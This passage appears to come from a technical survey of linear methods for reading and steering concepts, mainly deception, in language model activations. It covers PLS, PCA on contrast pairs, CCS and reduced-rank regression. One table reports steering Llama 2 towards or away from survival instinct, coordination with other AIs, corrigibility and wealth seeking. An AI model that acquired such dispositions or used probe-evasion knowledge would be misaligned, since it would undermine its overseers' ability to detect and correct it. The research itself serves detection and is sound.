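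The same idea proves that PLS always reaches least squares with enough components. The least-squares solution divides the part of Δμ along each principal axis by that axis's variance λ. If Δμ has non-zero parts along axes with m distinct non-zero variances, some polynomial q of degree m − 1 passes through all m points (λ, 1/λ), because a polynomial of that degree can pass through any m points with different horizontal positions. The vector q(Σ)Δμ is then the least-squares solution up to scale. It is a combination of Δμ, ΣΔμ, …, Σ^(m−1)Δμ, so it lies in the Krylov subspace for m components. PLS finds the best fit in that subspace, so with m components it finds the least-squares solution. When Σ has an inverse, that solution is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, the LDA direction.

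For 490 examples m can be as large as 489, but PLS often comes close to least squares with far fewer components, since a low-degree polynomial can approximate 1/λ over the variances that matter. PLS is usually stopped early on purpose, because the variance of a least-squares estimate contains a term 1/λ for every axis, so axes along which the activations barely vary make the estimate very unstable. Castelli and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error in which more components reduce the bias but tend to increase the variability. They also identify cases in which PLS becomes unstable because some component carries too little signal relative to the noise in the labels. Adding a ridge penalty fixes this but introduces some bias. Nobody can check the condition for this instability directly on real data, since it depends on the true covariances.

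Krämer compares such methods by how much each scales the least-squares solution along each principal axis. Regression on principal components multiplies it by 1 on the axes it keeps and by 0 on the rest. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights with a strength α, uses a factor of λ/(λ + α) on an axis with variance λ, so it shrinks quiet axes most and its factors never exceed 1. PLS factors can exceed 1. With one component in the two-dimensional example, they are 1.12 along the noisy axis and 0.10 along the quiet one, so the difference in means gives the noisy axis more weight than least squares does. Krämer points out that the standard argument against factors above 1 doesn't apply to PLS, because PLS chooses its factors using the labels. Capping the factors at 1 reduced the error in most of Krämer's tests, though only by a tiny amount.

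### One scale from least squares to principal components

A single formula covers LDA, the difference in means and PCA. Let R²(w) be the squared correlation between the scores along w and the label, and V(w) the variance of those scores. Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, chooses the direction of length 1 that maximises

J(w) = R²(w) · V(w)^γ

where γ sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0 only correlation matters, and the result is least squares. At γ = 1 the objective is the squared covariance with the label, up to a constant, so the result is the first PLS direction and hence the difference in means. As γ grows without limit, the label stops mattering and the result becomes the first principal component. Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, extends this from one direction to a sequence of them and from two classes to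 any kind of label.

Ridge regression turns out to lie on the same scale. Setting the derivative of log J to zero, with the length of w fixed at 1, gives

w ∝ (Σ + αI)⁻¹Δμ, with α = V(w) · γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0 the penalty α is zero. As γ approaches 1, α goes to infinity and the direction approaches Δμ, just as a logistic probe's direction does under a heavy penalty. Beyond γ = 1, α is negative and rises from minus infinity towards minus the largest variance. These negative penalties, which nobody would choose for ordinary regression, extend the scale to PCA. Jung's proof assumes that Δμ isn't perpendicular to the first principal axis, which is a mild condition.

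The two-dimensional example passes through these stages:

| Method | γ | Ridge penalty α | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, LDA | 0 | 0 | (1, 8) | 0.94 |
| Ridge regression | 0.36 | 1 | (1, 2) | 0.90 |
| Difference in means, first PLS direction | 1 | ∞ | (2, 1) | 0.81 |
| First principal component | ∞ | −5.05 | (1, 0.11) | 0.77 |

We can therefore move from the difference in means to LDA either by weakening a ridge penalty, which turns the direction smoothly, or by adding PLS components, which turns it in steps. The intermediate directions aren't identical, but both methods correct the high-variance axes first, where the data determine the covariance best. This makes PLS similar to the ridge-penalised probes that AI safety researchers already use, and a well-tuned PLS model is unlikely to detect a concept much better than a well-tuned ridge model on the same data.

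When there are more dimensions than examples, the ridge solutions approach the "maximal data piling" direction as γ approaches 0. All training examples of a class have the same score along this direction. Jung shows this on 56 lung cancer patients with 2,530 gene measurements each, where all patients with the same cancer subtype land on one point at γ = 0. LDA with a pseudo-inverse is a common but bad workaround, because it ignores the directions in which the estimated within-class covariance is zero, and those directions contain information about Δμ. The direction it finds is usually perpendicular to the data piling direction. In Jung's simulations with 50 training examples per class, 800 dimensions and independent coordinates, the pseudo-inverse version misclassified about 40% of new examples, compared with 25% for a direction whose γ was chosen by cross-validation.

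A direction from this scale can also classify well even when it is at a considerable angle to the true one. Jung studies what happens as the number of dimensions grows while the number of examples stays fixed, assuming that the variance is not dominated by a few axes. Suppose the class means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate and each class has 245 examples. The angle between the estimated and true directions then tends to 42 degrees, whatever the ridge penalty, but accuracy on new examples tends to 100%. Activations usually violate the assumption because a few axes dominate their variance, and Jung conjectures that the error is smaller in that case.

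### The Waterbirds experiment

The most direct recent test of the whole scale comes from image classification. Fel and colleagues used Waterbirds, the images of birds over land or water on which they also tested LEACE. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can classify them from the background alone. To prevent this, they found a direction for the background in the activations of DINOv2, which they kept frozen in this experiment. They then trained a classifier on those activations, with a penalty whenever its output depended on that direction. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that still relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land or on landbirds over water.

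They varied γ from 0 to 3 and trained classifiers with each resulting direction. At γ = 0, the Fisher or LDA end, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, worse than with a direction from logistic regression. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. It fell again closer to PCA, as the penalty began to restrict variation unrelated to the background. The nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better at γ = 1.5 than at the difference in means, but the linear one did not improve.

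Fel and colleagues attribute the poor result at γ = 0 to the difference between pattern and filter. The LDA direction relies on coordinates that vary little, so a classifier penalized along it can still use the background through the coordinates where the background varies most. This explanation is probably right, but estimation error may also have contributed. They estimated the directions from 512 validation images, which is a small sample for inverting the covariance matrix of DINOv2's 384-entry vectors.

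The experiment supports using the difference in means to change what a model relies on. It doesn't test detection, where the ranking should reverse as long as new data resemble the training data. Fel and colleagues kept the difference in means for the rest of their work, reasoning that it is the only direction on the plateau with a closed form. Jung's ridge formula also gives the others a closed form, but only once α has been chosen. In Jung's own real-data examples, cross-validation for classification accuracy chose values of γ between 0.2 and 2.19, so neither end of the scale performed best there either.

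### PLS on language models

Researchers have used PLS on language models mostly to study numeric properties. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions that track quantities such as a person's birth year or a town's population. For each of six properties, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known entities, with questions like "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They then fit PLS to predict the model's numeric answer, whether or not it was correct, from the 5,120-dimensional activation at the entity's last token, about a third of the way through the model.

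PLS predicted five of the six properties with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.79, and the sixth, elevation, with an R² of 0.43. For birth year, seven components reached 0.91. Heinzerling and Inui repeated the analysis with shuffled labels and with random vectors in place of the activations, and neither produced a predictive subspace. These controls are important because a regression on 1,000 examples in 5,120 dimensions can easily fit arbitrary numbers.

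Regression on principal components needed many more dimensions than PLS. Heinzerling and Inui reported subspaces of 2 to 17 dimensions, compared with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark used for similar properties. In chemistry, Kemsley (1996) had already found in *Discriminant analysis of high-dimensional data* that compressing data with PLS before LDA generally took fewer dimensions than using PCA.

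Heinzerling and Inui conclude that models encode each property in a subspace of a few dimensions, mostly two to six. The number of components is weak evidence for this because, with one label, even a seven-component model predicts birth year from a single direction β. The other six components may only cancel noise, as the heartbeat channel did.

They also tested whether the directions affect what the model writes, by shifting activations along one component at a time. For Karl Popper, shifting along the first birth-year component moved the answer from 1902 to 1941 at one extreme and to 1815 at the other. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the year was 0.91. It was 0.98 for the fifth component and 0.39 for the sixth, so the order in which PLS extracts components doesn't rank them by their effect on behaviour. Over 100 held-out entities, the correlation was 0.84 for birth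 year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.88 for elevation, which was one of the easiest properties to steer even though it was the hardest to read.

The shifts also affected properties they weren't meant to target. Moving activations along a birth-year direction changed the model's answers about death years too, with a correlation of 0.68. In Llama 2 13B, the correlation averaged 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the two were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some spillover is reasonable, since people born later also die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of the directions encode small and large in general, which PLS would pick up for any property that depends on it. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) also used PLS to study how models compare such quantities.

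PLS and PCA sometimes agree. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied how a model keeps track of which object is in which box. The model reads a list that places, for example, coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, then has to complete "Box Z contains the". Using PCA on 1,000 such texts, they found a direction in Llama 2 7B that encodes each box's place in the list. Moving Box Z's activation one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and larger steps led to objects further down the list. Putting filler words in front of the list hardly affected the direction, so it tracked order in the list and not simply position in the text.

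Dai and colleagues fitted PLS to the same problem, using the place in the list as the label. Its first direction predicted the order almost perfectly, and so did the first principal component. The texts followed a fixed template, so the order of the boxes was probably the largest source of variation in the activations. When a concept dominates the variance like this, its covariance with the activations points along the first principal axis, and every γ from 1 upwards gives nearly the same direction. Birth year is only one of many ways in which 1,000 famous people differ, and using it as the label made a large difference. Deception is likely to be more like birth year than box order in any dataset with varied topics.

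Since 2024 PLS has appeared in neighbouring problems:

- *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) used a single component to relate a leading singular vector, taken from each part of a model at successive training checkpoints, to the model's reasoning accuracy.
- *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used PLS to predict people's brain responses from the hidden states of a GPT model.
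- *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* replaced the principal components in an existing text-analysis method with PLS components, but its document vectors are averages of fixed word vectors, not language model activations.

No published study appears to have applied PLS by name to deception or harmfulness, though deception researchers have tried many other linear methods. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares detectors including logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and a two-dimensional subspace meant to separate truth from whether a statement is affirmative or negated. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reduces Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to 100 principal components and then fits a logistic probe. Kemsley's comparison would suggest replacing this combination with PLS.

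The gap is smaller than it sounds, because every study of the difference in means has tested PLS with one component. Nobody has reported whether two, five or ten components detect deception better than one on new data, or whether they do anything that a ridge penalty doesn't. *Partial least squares-discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) for classification of high-dimensional (HD) data* (Lee, Liong and Jemain, 2018) describes the versatility of PLS-DA as both a blessing and a curse, since users have many settings to optimise before they can rely on the result.

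## Principal components and contrast pairs

Deception is rarely the largest source of variation in a set of texts, so researchers usually apply principal component analysis (PCA) to contrast pairs. Several procedures for doing this are called "PCA", and one of them can discard the concept that the pairs were built to isolate.

### Four procedures for the same pairs

Suppose there are N pairs. Let aᵢ be the activation vector of the positive member of pair i, bᵢ that of the negative member, and dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ their difference. The average difference is d̄, and C is the covariance of the differences around d̄. Each procedure returns a unit vector w:

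- PCA of raw activations pools all 2N vectors, ignores the pairing and maximises wᵀΣw, where Σ is the total covariance.
- PCA of pair-centred activations subtracts the midpoint (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 from both members of each pair. This leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which average zero, so the procedure maximises the mean square (1/N) Σ (wᵀdᵢ)².
- PCA of pair differences uses the dᵢ themselves as data. Standard PCA subtracts the average first, so this procedure maximises the variance wᵀCw.
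- The mean of pair differences takes w ∝ d̄, which is the same vector as the difference in means, Δμ.

One identity connects the last three:

(1/N) Σ (wᵀdᵢ)² = wᵀCw + (wᵀd̄)²

Pair-centred PCA maximises the whole sum. PCA of differences maximises only the first term, which measures how much the differences vary, and the mean difference maximises only the second.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the extreme case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector v*. The mean difference and pair-centred PCA both recover v*, but PCA of the differences has no first component because the centred differences are all zero. In real data the differences always vary a little, so PCA of the differences does return a component, but with well-matched pairs it mostly describes the leftover noise. It can find the concept only if the concept's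 strength varies a lot from pair to pair.

For a less extreme case, suppose activations have three coordinates. The concept shifts the first by 2 in every pair. The second tracks an incidental matter of wording, which differs within pairs at random, with an average difference of zero. The third tracks topic, which both members share and which varies widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 5. The procedures then return:

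| Procedure | Wording difference has standard deviation 1 | Wording difference has standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA of raw activations | Topic | Topic |
| PCA of pair-centred activations | Concept | Wording |
| PCA of pair differences | Wording | Wording |
| Mean of pair differences | Concept | Concept |

Because the concept's squared shift is 4, pair-centred PCA finds the concept when the wording variance is 1 and the wording when that variance is 9. The wording differences cancel in a large sample, so they don't affect the mean.

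### Signs and random pairings

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) popularised PCA of differences for language models in *Representation Engineering*. For a behaviour such as honesty, they multiply every second difference by −1. The flipped differences then average close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing and the result is close to that of pair-centred PCA. Without the flips, running PCA on the differences with a routine that centres them, such as scikit-learn's, is a different method. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a steering toolkit, defines its default PCA direction without centring, which makes it equivalent to pair-centred PCA.

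These flips are separate from PCA's own sign ambiguity. Projections onto w and −w have the same variance, so PCA doesn't determine which end of its axis means "deceptive". Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, compare the average scores of the positive and negative examples and reverse w if the positive average is lower. This needs only a few labels.

For concepts such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues usually pair texts at random, without labels. The difference between the activations of two random texts has a mean of zero and twice the covariance of the activations, so PCA on these differences amounts to PCA on the raw activations, apart from a step that scales each difference to length 1. The supervision comes from the prompt, which asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer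 is". They read the activation at the last token, where truthfulness should be prominent.

### What pairing cancels

Subtracting the activations for one member of a contrast pair from those for the other removes what the two share. Zou and colleagues ask a chat model to "pretend" to be an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in another, and add the same statement after each instruction. They then cut the statement off after each token in turn. Each cut gives a pair with identical text after the instruction, so topic and length largely cancel.

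Regrouping the same texts into different pairs changes the PCA directions but not the mean difference, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Choosing matched texts still makes the estimate of the mean difference more precise. If content shared by both members of a pair accounts for a share ρ of the within-class variance along some direction, the sampling variance of the mean difference along that direction is 1 − ρ times what it would be with unrelated texts. At ρ = 0.9, 100 matched pairs estimate the mean difference as precisely as 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts drawn independently.

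Pairing can't remove anything that always changes together with the concept. In the honesty pairs, the difference also contains the effects of the word "dishonest" and of being told to play a disreputable character, and adding more pairs doesn't remove them. Reading activations from the statement doesn't remove them either, because attention carries information from the instruction to later tokens. Dialz builds pairs similarly, combining a fixed opening such as "Act as if you are extremely" with each of two opposing phrases.

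Varying the phrasing across pairs averages out the effect of particular words, but not the effect of being given an instruction. In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) contrast each target word with many other words instead of a fixed opposite. They had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each of 40,000 words, subtracted the activations for other words' scenarios from those for the target word's, and took the first principal component of the normalised differences. This prevents any single opposing phrase from dominating the direction. But the differences also contain all the variation among the other words, which the first component may capture instead of the target concept.

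### The mean against principal components in steering

Im and Li compared the mean of differences, PCA of differences, PCA of raw activations and a logistic classifier as ways to find a steering vector. They prove that the mean is optimal in the following sense. If v is added to every negative example's activation, the expected squared distance to its positive partner is

L(v) = E‖a − b − v‖²

The gradient of the expected squared distance is 2v − 2E(a − b), which is zero only when v is the mean difference. The proof holds for any distribution of pairs with finite means, but it doesn't show that moving activations closer to their partners changes the model's behaviour. The mean is optimal partly because Im and Li chose squared distance, which the mean always minimises.

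They then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on seven behaviours, with two-option questions. A pair consisted of a question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the same question followed by the other letter. They added each vector at layer 13 and used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3, or between −0.5 and −3 to steer away from the behaviour. Each cell below gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behaviour, first after steering towards it and then after steering away:

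| Behaviour | Mean of differences | PCA of differences | PCA of raw activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69 / 14 | 47 / 24 | 47 / 35 | 42 / 21 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 86 / 24 | 64 / 51 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 37 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65 / 32 | 51 / 41 | 51 / 41 | 54 / 37 |
| Refusal | 88 / 23 | 64 / 63 | 65 / 64 | 79 / 49 |
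| Self-awareness | 65 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 36 / 33 | 40 / 18 |
| Survival instinct | 62 / 22 | 55 / 34 | 55 / 34 | 43 / 34 |
| Wealth seeking | 64 / 28 | 54 / 44 | 54 / 44 | 56 / 36 |

The mean did best in every row and in both directions. On refusal, the PCA vectors had almost no effect, since steering towards the behaviour and away from it gave nearly the same probability. In Im and Li's plot of the corrigibility activations, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector. The answer letters may explain the PCA results. If the behaviour corresponds to A in about half the questions and B in the rest, the letter's contribution to the differences has a large variance but an average near zero, like the wording coordinate in the three-coordinate example.

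Parts of the set-up favoured the mean difference. Im and Li scaled principal components to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length. The multiplier was at most 3, so a component could move activations by at most 3 units, however long the mean difference was. They scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which made it much shorter than the mean difference on corrigibility, although the two pointed in similar directions. They also chose the layer based on how well the mean difference steered there. The results therefore show that the mean difference is a good default, but they don't measure the quality of the directions alone.

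The ranking was less clear for open-ended answers. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings at multipliers of +1 and −1. The mean produced the largest change on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three, with a wide margin on corrigibility (7.6 points against 2.3). Neither PCA method was best on any behaviour.

Im and Li also looked separately at multiple-choice questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer on all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. They point out that the mean difference is designed to move negative examples to where the positive ones are, so it can push examples that are already positive too far.

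Xu and colleagues obtained a different ranking with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Steering with PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while steering with the mean raised it to 56.8%. The mean was slightly ahead in free answers, and on both measures with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This exception is hard to interpret because EasySteer offers both pair-centred PCA and PCA of differences, and the results table lists the method only as "PCA".

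### Contrast-consistent search

The mean is useless if nobody knows which member of each pair is positive. Burns, Ye and colleagues studied this case in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because they wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when people can't check the answer. They made two copies of a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and added "Yes" to one and "No" to the other, which gave one true text and one false text without labelling either.

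They first subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The difference within a pair becomes dᵢ − d̄. This is the same centring that discards the concept in honest and deceptive pairs. Here it helps because it removes the contrast between "Yes" and "No", which is the same in every pair, but not the contrast between true and false, which changes sign with the correct answer. It works best when the correct answers are balanced. If 90% of them were "Yes", centring would leave only 36% of the differences' mean square along the truth direction.

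Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true. For each pair it minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ in "No". The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term requires one of the two to be close to 0. The answer to the question is "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) exceeds 0.5. Like PCA, the objective leaves the sign open, so Burns and colleagues report the better of the two possible labellings. With 400 test questions, this would lift a random guesser's expected accuracy from 50% to about 52%.

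CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The first principal component of the centred differences did almost as well as CCS, at 70.1%. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. If X and Y are the projections of the two centred members onto a direction, then

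Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term increases the variance when the projections have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. High-variance directions therefore tend to have a low CCS loss.

### Prominent features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS objective isn't specific to truth. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, has a corresponding probe with zero loss. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text, so its probabilities add up to 1 and are fully confident. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such property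 or that training will find that probe.

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training does find some of them. They asked a model to judge the sentiment of film reviews, adding "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, PCA, k-means clustering and CCS all fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. In a more realistic version, they added to the prompt that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion. They note that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the appended answer. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all their experiments.

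Pairing did not prevent the Banana result, even though both members of a pair end in the same word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". The difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts then depends on the final word, and subtracting one average from the whole dataset does not remove that dependence.

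To correct this, Laurito and colleagues cluster the pairs by their midpoints, where the effects of the answer and its truth largely cancel, and normalise within each cluster. With Mistral-7B and random words, this raised the accuracy of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81 and that of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, while logistic regression reached 0.94. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish the model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

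In one of the earlier experiments, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and almost half the CCS probes tracked her answers. Laurito and colleagues also failed to replicate this result in three other models, where accuracy was high with and without their correction. The evidence that unsupervised methods pick up obvious features of the text is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they pick up implied beliefs.

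### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA, which Abid and colleagues published in 2018, compares two whole datasets and needs no pairs. The target dataset contains the variation of interest, and the background dataset contains only unwanted variation. The method maximises

wᵀ(Σ_target − αΣ_background)w

over unit vectors, where α sets the penalty for background variation. At α = 0 it is ordinary PCA of the target data. Researchers could use a mixture of honest and deceptive replies as the target, and honest replies on the same topics as the background, without labelling any reply in the mixture.

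With full labels, contrastive PCA covers the same range as continuum regression, from PCA through the difference in means to LDA. The target is all the examples, and the background is the same examples with their class means subtracted. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the two covariances differ by π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of positives, so setting the background's weight α to 1 gives exactly the difference in means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction is the first principal component, (1, 0.11), at α = 0, the difference in means, (2, 1), at α = 1, and the LDA direction, (1, 8), at α = 2.25.

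Without labels, contrastive PCA depends on how well the background matches the unwanted variation in the target. If the target replies also vary more in length than the background replies, it may return a direction that tracks length. It also misses any feature that all the target examples share, because it computes each covariance around that dataset's own average. A target of only deceptive replies would therefore be a poor choice for finding deception.

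### When PCA is useful

PCA is most useful when labels are scarce. Zou and colleagues typically use 5 to 128 pairs, and Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes worked with a single pair, although results varied widely between datasets. Small samples are risky for PCA too. In Zou and colleagues' question-answering tests, a small fraction of runs could do much worse than average because the first component had picked up a superficial feature of the sampled texts.

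PCA can also reduce the number of dimensions before researchers fit a supervised method. For example, with 490 examples projected onto 100 principal components, the within-class covariance normally has an inverse, so LDA becomes possible without a penalty. PCA doesn't use labels, so researchers can estimate the components from a much larger set of unlabelled activations. Far fewer than p components can be enough. Luo and colleagues joined their concept vectors from 19 layers into vectors with 97,280 entries and kept 95% of the variance with 1,712 components. However, they had only 10,000 of these vectors, which could span at most 10,000 dimensions.

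PCA may drop directions that contain part of the concept. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the first component limits any later classifier to an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for LDA on both coordinates. Low-variance directions are often mostly noise, but PCA can't distinguish noise from a low-variance signal, and the components with the most variance don't necessarily generalize to new data.

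## Reduced-rank regression for several labels at once

Some datasets label several kinds of deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* took part of its training data from DolusChat, which labels each lie as a fabrication, an omission or an exaggeration. Training a separate probe for each kind gives three directions, but it doesn't show whether fewer would predict the labels as well. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) predicts all the labels together through a limited number of shared directions, so researchers can compare how well one, two or three directions predict them.

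### From least squares to shared directions

Let Y be an n × q matrix with one column per label, centred like X. Ordinary least squares finds a p × q coefficient matrix B that minimises ‖Y − XB‖², the total squared error over all examples and labels. Each column of B is the direction for one label. RRR minimises the same error but limits B to rank r, so B factors as UVᵀ. The r columns of U are the shared directions in activation space, and V determines how their scores combine to predict each label.

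Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give the solution in three steps:

1. Fit every label by least squares, B̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and compute the fitted labels Ŷ = XB̂.
2. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of Ŷ, which splits it into rank-one parts in decreasing order of size. The first r right singular vectors become the columns of V.
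3. Set U = B̂V.

These steps work because the least-squares errors Y − Ŷ are perpendicular to everything that a linear function of X can produce. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖²

The first term doesn't depend on B, so RRR reduces to finding the rank-r matrix closest to Ŷ, and truncating the SVD gives that matrix. Each column of V is a combination of labels, such as the sum of all three or fabrication minus omission. The matching column of U is the least-squares direction for that combination.

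Training the probes separately and taking the SVD of their stacked weight vectors generally gives a different answer from RRR unless activations vary equally in all directions. This is because a large weight contributes little to the predictions if activations hardly vary along it. Suppose one direction has weight 2 and variance 1, and another has weight 1 and variance 9. The SVD ranks the first higher, but RRR ranks the second higher because the second explains 1² × 9 = 9 units of label variance and the first explains 2² × 1 = 4.

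When examples are scarce, Wu and Pillow replace B̂ with the ridge estimate and keep the other steps. This is a good approximation, but to minimise the penalised error exactly, the columns of V must be the top eigenvectors of YᵀXB̂, where B̂ is now the ridge estimate. These can differ slightly from the singular vectors of Ŷ.

### One label, or too few examples

With a single yes-or-no label, B has one column, so its rank is 1. RRR is therefore the same as ordinary least squares and finds the same direction as LDA. Coding "honest" and "deceptive" as two columns doesn't change this, because each column determines the other.

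Mutually exclusive labels can make RRR keep the directions that distinguish kinds of lies before the direction that all lies share. Suppose half the replies are honest, the rest are divided equally among fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and each kind of lie has its own label column. The combination of labels that separates lies from honest replies then has half the variance of a combination that separates one kind of lie from another, so RRR ranks it lower if both are equally predictable. Adding a fourth column for deception in general corrects this.

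The most serious problem arises when there are at least as many dimensions as examples. With 490 replies and 4,096 dimensions, the activation vectors are normally linearly independent, so least squares without a penalty can reproduce any labels exactly. Ŷ then equals Y, and step 2 becomes an SVD of the labels. Replacing the activations with random numbers would give the same combinations in V and the same singular values. The activations only affect step 3, which finds weights that reproduce the chosen combinations. If annotators often mark the same replies as both fabrication and exaggeration, RRR will favour a shared direction whether or not the model represents anything the two have in common.

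A ridge penalty prevents the exact fit. It shrinks the fitted labels less along directions in which the activations vary widely, so the activations influence which label combinations the model keeps. The penalty and the rank both have to be chosen on held-out data, and the best value of each depends on the other. Wu and Pillow used recordings of 111 neurons in one visual area of a primate's brain to predict the activity of 37 neurons in another. Held-out performance peaked at rank 4 without a penalty and at rank 7 with one, so the estimated rank depends on how the model was fitted as well as on the data.

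### RRR, PLS and canonical correlation

PLS also handles several labels, as does canonical correlation analysis (CCA). All three methods pair a score Xu with a combination of labels Yv and maximise the covariance between them. They differ in what they hold fixed, which *Generalized eigen, singular value, and partial least squares decompositions* (2020) describes as using no constraints, one set or two:

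- PLS fixes only the lengths of u and v, so it favours activation directions and label combinations with high variance.
- RRR fixes the variance of the activation score and the length of v, so it maximises the label variance explained.
- CCA fixes the variance of both, so only their correlation matters.

Suppose a dataset has three labels, fabrication, omission and exaggeration, which can occur in the same reply. Each has variance 1, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The labels then have three uncorrelated combinations of length 1: their scaled sum, with variance 2, and two contrasts, with variance 0.5 each. Let the activations have three uncorrelated coordinates, each of which tracks one combination:

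| Coordinate and what it tracks | Variance of coordinate | Squared correlation (CCA) | Label variance explained (RRR) | Squared covariance (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all three labels | 1 | 0.5 | **1.0** | 1.0 |
| 2: fabrication against omission | 1 | **0.9** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3: exaggeration against the other two | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **2.5** |

When limited to one direction, each method selects a different coordinate. RRR selects the general one, which explains 1.0 of the labels' total variance of 3. CCA selects the second because its correlation is highest, although fabrication and omission differ in relatively few replies. PLS selects the third, which varies most but predicts the labels worst. With all three directions, the methods span the same space and explain the same 52% of the label variance.

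RRR is the natural choice for finding how many directions the labels share, but the result depends on how the labels are scaled. A yes-or-no label that applies to half the examples has a variance of 0.25, while one that applies to 5% has a variance of about 0.05. Without standardisation, RRR gives the more common label about five times as much influence. Whitening the labels turns RRR into CCA. *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (2024) uses this connection to compute CCA. The exact solution to ridge-penalised RRR approaches PLS as the penalty grows, just as a heavily penalised probe approaches the difference in means.

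CCA overfits particularly easily. When least squares can reproduce any label exactly, every canonical correlation is 1. Even with slightly more examples than variables, the correlations can be meaningless. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated an influential analysis of brain connectivity and symptoms, with about 1.3 people per variable. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but neither was significant in a permutation test, and both fell to about zero on test data. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* found that about 1,000 people were too few for either CCA or PLS to find stable links between brain images and behaviour, while 20,000 were enough.

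### Predicting brain activity from activations

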